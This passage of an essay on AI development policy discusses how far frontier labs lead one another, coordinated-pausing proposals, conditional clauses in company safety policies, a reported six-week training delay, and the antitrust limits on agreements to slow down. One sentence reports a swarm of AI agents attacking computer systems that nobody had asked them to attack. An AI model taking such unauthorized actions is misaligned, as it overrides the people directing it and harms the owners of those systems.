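People also disagree about how large a lead the careful companies would have when they needed it. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare at the critical point. If that is right, a final pause by Anthropic alone would achieve very little, and Plan C would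 depend on several companies agreeing just when defecting was most tempting.

A short lead is enough only if alignment needs little extra time. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even one or two extra years before AI reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than America's lead over China. If Lifland is right, no company's lead is worth protecting for its own sake, and a pause is useful mainly if it leads to an international agreement. Someone who thinks a few months would be enough has much more reason to keep the careful companies in front.

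The value of an early pause also depends on when safety research is most productive. Suppose a leading laboratory uses one month of its lead for a trial pause that might persuade everyone to stop for a year. If all months are equally useful for research, the trial is worthwhile when the chance of persuading everyone is above one in 12. Alexander could reply that a month just before the danger is worth more, because researchers can then study the systems that matter. If that later month is worth three months now, the chance has to be above one in four.

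Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends Alexander by arguing that safety measures take resources that only companies with a lead can spare, and that if the leaders paused, those behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, although Decker says this did not affect the views in it. The argument depends on followers advancing independently of the leader. If they learn much of what they know from the leader, as seems likely for Chinese developers, a careful company that widens its lead also helps its followers advance.

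It is also unclear what makes a developer more cautious. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down in 2026: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Neither reason was another company's restraint. If accidents change executives' minds more than examples of restraint do, a laboratory might influence its rivals more by publishing evidence of danger than by pausing quietly.

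### Promises that depend on rivals

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would pause related work too. They would all study the danger and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

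Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run the scheme. Developers could take part voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, be required by law to take part, or hire the same auditor and promise to pause if any of their models failed. A shared auditor would solve part of the evidence problem, because it would see every model and no developer would have to guess what its rivals had found. But Alaga and Schuett warned that some versions of the scheme could break competition law.

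The leading companies wrote individual safety policies instead, and this practice did spread. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such policies. However, publishing a policy is easy, and each of the three companies later allowed its commitments to depend partly on what its rivals do.

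Anthropic's October 2024 policy said that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, Anthropic promised to admit how high the overall risk was and to press the American government for regulation. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

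Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026. It had promised to hold back models if its safeguards were inadequate, with a narrow exception for rivals' conduct. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to *Time*, Anthropic now planned to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

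These clauses let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival does, so one careless company can weaken everyone's. They do not oblige a company to match a more careful rival. OpenAI's 2018 charter came closer to such an obligation by saying that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to building AGI first, and would help it instead.

In June 2026 Anthropic called on developers to create a way to slow down or pause if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage. It also warned that slowing down alone could backfire if less cautious developers kept going (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). That year it offered to pause if others verifiably did the same.

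Such an offer can leave everyone waiting. If three laboratories each promise to pause once the other two have paused, all three can keep their promises without ever pausing. They could avoid this by promising to pause on the same date, provided that all three had signed by then. The Paris climate agreement similarly took effect only after at least 55 countries with 55 per cent of the world's emissions had joined. Alternatively, one laboratory could pause first for a limited time, as Irving suggests.

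The requirement to act "verifiably" is another obstacle, because a rival cannot meet it until someone has a reliable way to check. Better inspection methods would therefore make every later offer more useful.

### From an open letter to a six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They asked for the means to slow down together, which is a much smaller request than asking their own employers to stop.

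Amodei took up the idea in September with a three-step plan. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Karpf, who noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had responded favourably, questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

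The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also from September, encouraged similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei. Like Anthropic's commitment, it supported the use of evaluators, which are fairly cheap. But it did not limit the speed of development, a step that would make companies lose their competitive position. It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example influenced the government. Even so, evaluators could make a later agreement easier by showing each company what the others are building.

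On 30 November Anthropic said it had delayed its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pretraining would not begin until at least January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

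Lifland estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continued, though this estimate is probably slightly too low. Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days before using a new model to help develop its successors. If it did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects that AI would fully automate that research about two weeks later than otherwise and become able to do nearly all office work four weeks later. The waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

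Anthropic's delay will therefore matter much more if other companies copy it. OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails, according to Lotz, but a company gives up much less by supporting a rule than by postponing a model. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said the delay was not a response to any particular incident. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was willing to give up some time, but they did not learn of any new danger that might change their own plans.

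A rival that wanted to follow would also have to decide what to copy. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to enforce it. A company could delay its next training run, slow all its capability research or wait longer before using new models internally, and these differ greatly in what the company gives up and in their effect. Irving's laboratory could start with its own definition, but it could not tell whether others had joined until they shared one.

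Amodei thinks a leading company can raise standards across the industry, because rivals copy the practices that help it recruit. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that being in the lead makes it more effective but also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. This is a poor trade if even the best practices are inadequate, as he believes they are.

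If OpenAI or Google postponed a scheduled training run and cited Anthropic's delay as a reason in its internal records, that would be much stronger evidence that restraint spreads. The internal records matter because a delay caused by a chip shortage could look the same from outside.

### Why companies can slow alone but may not agree to

American competition law treats slowing alone differently from agreeing to slow together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so it does not cover a company that decides on its own to postpone a model. If two rivals agree to postpone theirs, customers lose the competition between them, and a court may find the agreement illegal whatever its purpose.

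Competition authorities have acted against carmakers over agreements about technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might view an agreement among AI companies to pause more kindly, because they would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than a protective one.

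But an American court might refuse to consider whether the competition itself was dangerous. A society of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 and said such arguments belonged in Congress. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they claimed racing was too dangerous. They have more freedom to share safety findings or write technical standards, as long as they don't use these as a cover for limiting output.

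Conditional offers to pause carry a legal risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, an advertising company, because its chief executive had offered to end a price war with its main rival during a call with investors. The commission can object to such an offer even if the rival never accepts. A public promise to pause if named competitors also pause looks somewhat similar, though it concerns research instead of prices and has a safety purpose. An unconditional pause is therefore legally safer than a conditional one, though the company may lose more by it.

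The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, less than a week after Amodei's essay began circulating widely. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement, and the subscribers would also have to show that the agreement had harmed them. But even a weak case can lead lawyers to advise their clients not to discuss pacing with competitors.

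Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They have reason to be suspicious, since an agreement to slow down could also protect the leading companies from newer rivals and keep prices high. A narrow exemption could limit this danger by covering only specified safety measures and requiring officials to attend the talks.

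Congress could also impose a speed limit itself, and companies can lobby for one together because the Supreme Court protects joint petitions to the government. The Justice Department can say in advance that it does not plan to challenge an arrangement, although private customers could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, companies that join a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government gain a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power during the Covid pandemic to let companies coordinate medical supplies, so AI would not require a new procedure.
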